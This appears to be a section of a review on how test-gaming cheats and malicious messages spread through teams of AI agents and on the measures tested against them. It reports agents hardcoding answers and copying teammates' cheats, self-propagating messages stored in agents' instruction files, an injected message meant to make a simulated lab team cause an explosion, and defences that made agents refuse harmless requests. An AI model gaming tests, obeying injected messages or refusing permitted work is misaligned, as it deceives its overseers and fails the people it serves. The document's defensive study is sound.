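Marking a violation as rejected in a team's shared record has limited effect, because the entry still contains working code that other agents can copy. Operators can also hide the violation, let agents warn one another, change the agents' instructions, or change which agents read each other's work. Researchers have tested several of these measures on language models, though often against persuasion or deliberate attacks rather than imitation.

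### Marking a cheat as rejected

Vaid showed one set of agents a teammate's accepted cheat. Another set saw the same cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalised. The copying rate was 96% in the first set and 68% in the second. The penalty may have reduced copying as much as the reversal did, since the note included both. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing agents also complied more often after reading that another company had been fined.

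In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and assigned the label. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. Some of them would probably have cheated anyway. Vaid does not compare them with agents that saw no cheat, and in his other experiments the same model cheated in 0% to 44% of cases when the record was empty, depending on its instructions.

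A general disclaimer had little effect on copying. Among agents running on gpt-4.1, copying fell from 86% to 80% when the record had a header saying that it only described what teammates had done.

Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. In the leap-year job, a hidden test with the correct answer for 1900 would catch the hardcoded line before anyone saw it labelled as accepted. He did not test this recommendation, which works only if the hidden tests don't repeat the mistake in the visible ones.

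### Taking a cheat out of view

Labelling an entry "rejected" stops the behaviour from seeming permitted, but other agents can still read the method. Deleting the entry also hides the method from every agent that has not yet read it. If Vaid's system had deleted everything the reviewer rejected, only one of the 172 cheats would have stayed in the record. Vaid did not test deletion and leaves it as a question for future research.

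Deleting the cheat does not affect agents that have already read it, because the code stays in their contexts. It also leaves the original cause in place. After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents facing the same impossible tasks built another within about a day.

Hu and colleagues worked out how selective a reviewer has to be if only approved work reaches the next agent. Suppose a cheat's share of the passed-on work multiplies by R at each step without review. If the reviewer approves a fraction a_H of cheats and a fraction a_N of other passing work, the new factor is

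R × a_H/a_N.

If R is 2, a reviewer that approves 20% of cheats and 80% of honest work lowers R to 2 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.5, and the cheat fades. A reviewer that rejects half of everything leaves R at 2, because it removes honest work and cheats at the same rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had an estimated R of 3.4 on hard tasks when the cheats came with comments justifying them, so a reviewer would have to approve cheats less than 29% as often as honest work for the cheats to fade. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3.

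Hu and colleagues' experiments with reviewers measured how many cheats got out of a team whose planner had learned to cheat. Reviewers blocked most of them. However, most reviewers approved more cheats when told that the code had passed all its tests, so it is probably better not to show them the test results. When the reviewer's objections went back to the programmer for another attempt, all the reviewers reduced the number of cheats that got out, several of them to zero or nearly zero. But even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions. Asking programmers to check their own code before submitting it also reduced cheating in every model tested, though most models still cheated sometimes. The experiments did not include a chain of agents with a reviewer at each step, so the formula's prediction about spread is untested.

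Researchers also tested adding honest work instead of removing cheats. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents where the exit trick was spreading, they mixed correct solutions into the work available to the next agent. They predicted from their model that the cheat would decline once correct solutions made up about 53% of that work. It persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%, although they ran only three chains at each level.

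Another of their experiments had a similar result. An agent combined four candidate programs, one of them a cheat that passed the tests, into a final version. When the agent was Claude Opus 4.7, the final version was a cheat in up to 43% of cases if none of the honest candidates passed, but in fewer than 1% if at least one did. Adding honest work requires correct solutions to tasks that the agents often fail. It also can't work when a test is broken, because then no honest solution passes.

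### Warnings from honest agents

Agents in Vaid's teams could also read a chat. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate also posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. In a later experiment, agents could see six teammates' work, including one cheat. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

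Timing mattered more than the number of warnings. After the same single warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". This fits the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission, so a teammate's warning that something is forbidden counts for less once the grading system appears to have allowed it. Operators who want warnings to work should therefore leave time for objections before accepting any work.

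An honest agent's note in the record itself had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. But the cheat in that record was already labelled "accepted", so the note may have failed because it came too late rather than because of where it was placed.

Warnings also slowed the spread in Vaid's networks of 256 agents. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure, compared with 30% when the planted agents stayed silent. The warnings may have helped partly by explaining why honest code was failing, since seeing it fail without explanation made agents more likely to cheat.

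All these warnings were part of the design. In practice, an agent first has to notice the cheat and choose to warn others, which some models do far more readily than others. A system that acts on warnings also lets a dishonest or mistaken agent discredit good work, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

### Warnings in an agent's instructions

An operator can put a warning in every agent's standing instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph that described "mind viruses" as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It stopped nearly all spread of messages that asked agents to take an action and pass the request on. The warning still worked against new messages that the researchers evolved to get past it. Many warned agents also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to delete the message from its own instructions.

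The warning works by telling agents to look for text that contains instructions to pass it on. A hardcoded answer in a teammate's file contains no such instructions, so the same warning might not stop an agent from copying it. A warning can also make agents suspicious of legitimate requests.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the team cause an explosion. In each condition, all the agents had the same defence. This was either an instruction to be wary of suspicious messages, an instruction to resist them actively and warn others, or a "vaccine", a false memory of having dealt safely with a different malicious request. To measure whether the defences also made agents less cooperative, the researchers separately asked them to do things that were unusual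 but harmless.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to resist and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The differences in safety between the four defences are small compared with the margins of error, but the defences differ widely in how much they reduce agents' acceptance of harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of these requests when it had no defence, but only 17% when it was instructed to resist and warn others. The memories did not reduce acceptance, perhaps because agents learn from an example of one bad request what to refuse without coming to distrust requests in general.

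All the models were OpenAI's from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The safety measure is also lenient, because it counted a run as safe if the agents stopped communicating. An operator should still test both whether agents resist attacks and whether they carry out legitimate requests, since a team that refuses everything will look secure if the operator measures only how often attacks succeed.

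### When safety instructions backfire

Safety instructions could also make a group behave worse. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents living in a facility with an increasingly coercive authority figure. He varied how many agents were instructed to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. As that number rose, an index of "collective pathology" fell by 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.8 in Japanese. In a larger set of simulations in 16 languages, the instructions lowered the index in eight and either raised it or had no effect in the other eight. When Fukui repeated the comparison on three models, the English result held for all of them, but the Japanese result depended on the model.

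The index makes this result hard to interpret. A program counted words and punctuation. Private thoughts and sexual vocabulary raised the score, while protective vocabulary lowered it. An agent that named the sexual coercion to object to it, or that paused to think, would have raised the score, so a higher score does not necessarily mean worse behaviour. The safety instructions were also in English even when the agents spoke another language, which could have contributed to the difference. The study is a good reason to test safety instructions in the language the agents will use, but it is weak evidence that such instructions cause harm.

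### Reminding agents of their own traits

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) looked for shifts in an agent's general attitudes. Three agents played five rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking before they chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, the agents answered yes-or-no questions that measured 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

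In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In others, one player had neutral instructions, one was told to value honesty and others' well-being, and one was told to win by any means, including deception. The researchers tried two remedies in these mixed games. The first repeated the neutral player's instructions before each of its turns. The second added reminders of that player's own traits, such as a statement that it believes in treating people with kindness. The researchers chose the reminders from traits for which the model had agreed with at least 85% of the statements before the game.

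The table shows how the neutral player's Machiavellianism score changed during a game, in percentage points.

| Model | All neutral | Mixed | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, with trait reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Playing a competitive game can change a model's answers even without a malicious player, so the first column is the right baseline for peer influence. The malicious and benevolent players together added 30 points for Llama and 11 for DeepSeek, but only about one for each of the other two models.

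Repeating the instructions raised the score in all four models compared with the mixed games without a remedy. Qwen's score, which had fallen in those games, rose instead. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's good tendencies don't come from its instructions, so repeating the instructions doesn't reinforce them. The instructions described the agent as a competitive game player, so a simpler explanation may be that each repetition reminded it to compete.

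Trait reminders did better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons across the traits and models. But the reminders came from the same collection of statements used to measure the traits. A model just reminded that it believes in kindness will probably answer questions about kindness accordingly, even if it would treat another player no better. The method takes little compute and needs no access to a model's weights, so it would be easy to test on something agents do, such as hardcoding an answer.

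### Fewer links, separate groups and fresh contexts

Operators can also change what agents can read. These structural measures follow from the mathematics of contagion, but there is less evidence for them than for warnings and reviews.

Halving the number of agents that read each violation should halve the reproduction number, if everything else stays the same. In the closest test, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first agent reach the others only through one intermediary. Few agents converted, but the researchers had evolved the ideologies in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so ideologies evolved for the restricted layout might have spread better.

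Links between agents also let corrections spread. The warnings in Vaid's work and the honest solutions in Hu and colleagues' work reduced cheating only because agents could read them. A team with fewer links might therefore contain cheating better but recover from it more slowly.

Dividing agents into groups limits the total damage if the groups are actually separate, which they were not in OpenAI's tests. However, if the operator puts all the instances of one susceptible model in the same group, a behaviour that would have died out in mixed groups can spread.

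Some direct evidence supports giving each new task to a fresh agent. In Vaid's experiment, the tendency to cheat again largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. But Papadopoulos and colleagues wiped their agents' contexts after every meeting, and messages still spread through files. Of the agents that adopted a message asking for an action, 88% had saved it in the file that held their standing instructions, which they were free to edit. Making that file read-only should therefore remove the main place where such messages were kept. The researchers did not test this, and it would also stop agents from recording legitimate lessons there.

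The way software presents a channel to agents can also limit the spread of a behaviour. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that they were on a social network, the messages spread much less because the agents had less trust in what they read. On a full imitation of such a site, where unrelated posts competed for attention, the method used to create the earlier messages failed to produce one that spread well.

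### Mixing models

Running a team on several different models might limit similarity-based imitation. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here compared how a violation spreads in mixed and uniform teams. It also depends partly on agents preferring to copy peers that run on the same model, which experiments have not clearly shown.

Mixing models can still help if the added agents rarely copy violations from any agent, but it does little if the models share a weakness. Hu and colleagues found that after five examples of the conftest trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73.0%. Although these models come from different developers, replacing half the agents in a team of one model with the other would barely change how often the team copied that trick. Adding GPT-5.5 would help, since it copied the trick in 0.2% of cases at the first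 attempt, but the benefit would be smaller than that rate implies because it cheated more often after failing.

Mixing models increases the spread of a behaviour if the added model is more likely to copy it. Suppose five agents read each violation and each copies it with probability 0.1, so that each violation leads to 0.5 more on average. The operator then replaces half the team with instances of a model that copies with probability 0.5. The average probability rises to 0.3 and each violation now leads to 1.5 more, so the behaviour spreads instead of dying out.

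Choosing models that resist a particular violation is therefore a safer aim than simply using different models. Variety should matter more when one agent's influence on another depends on shared weights, as it may in the "Thought Virus" chains.

### Spreading good behaviour from one agent

If agents influence one another, a well-behaved agent might improve the rest. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game between two teams of five. In each round, each team discusses whether to cooperate with the other and then votes. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6.

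Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on a larger model's arguments for cooperation. They then placed this "seed" agent among four untrained agents running on the same base model. Cooperation rose from 24.8% to 62.2% of rounds, and reached 95.6% when all five agents were seeds.

The seed also has a vote, so part of the increase is automatic. When the researchers let the seed state its choice but not argue for it, cooperation was 38%. About 13 of the 37 points therefore came from the seed's vote and stated choice, and the other 24 from its arguments, which suggests persuasion more than imitation. In Laurmaa's folder test, by contrast, teammates' actions influenced the agent but their arguments did not. This may be because Laurmaa's teammates were urging the agent to break a rule, while the seed was recommending a legitimate move in a game.

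The effect partly persisted after untrained agents replaced the seeds in highly cooperative teams. Cooperation fell from 93% to 64% in teams that had contained one seed, and from 100% to 83% in teams that had contained three. The agents could still see that their team had cooperated in the previous round, so they may have been continuing a pattern rather than acting on a conviction.

Sharing a model with the seed made little difference. Among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, cooperation rose from about 65% to 92% with one Qwen seed, and from 63% to 97% with a seed trained from Llama. Results varied too much between runs for the difference between these increases to mean much.

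Seeds were much less effective when agents met in pairs. In a simulated world where 100 agents had to trade food to survive, a population of only trained agents completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. That difference measures the effect of training, while trades between untrained agents show whether the behaviour spread. Untrained agents completed 34.8% of their trades with one another when the population had no seeds, 34.5% when seeds made up a fifth of it, and 38.2% when seeds made up half. The benefit was larger late in the simulation, when they completed 55% of these trades with half the population seeds and 18% with none. *Alignment Propagation*, a shorter account of the work by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, concludes that seeds have to make up 20% of a group that talks together but about 50% when agents negotiate in pairs.

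The same method can spread bad behaviour. Hsing and colleagues trained another seed to argue for defection and put it among untrained Llama agents, and cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. They tested the two kinds of seed separately, so it is unclear which would prevail if both were on the same team.
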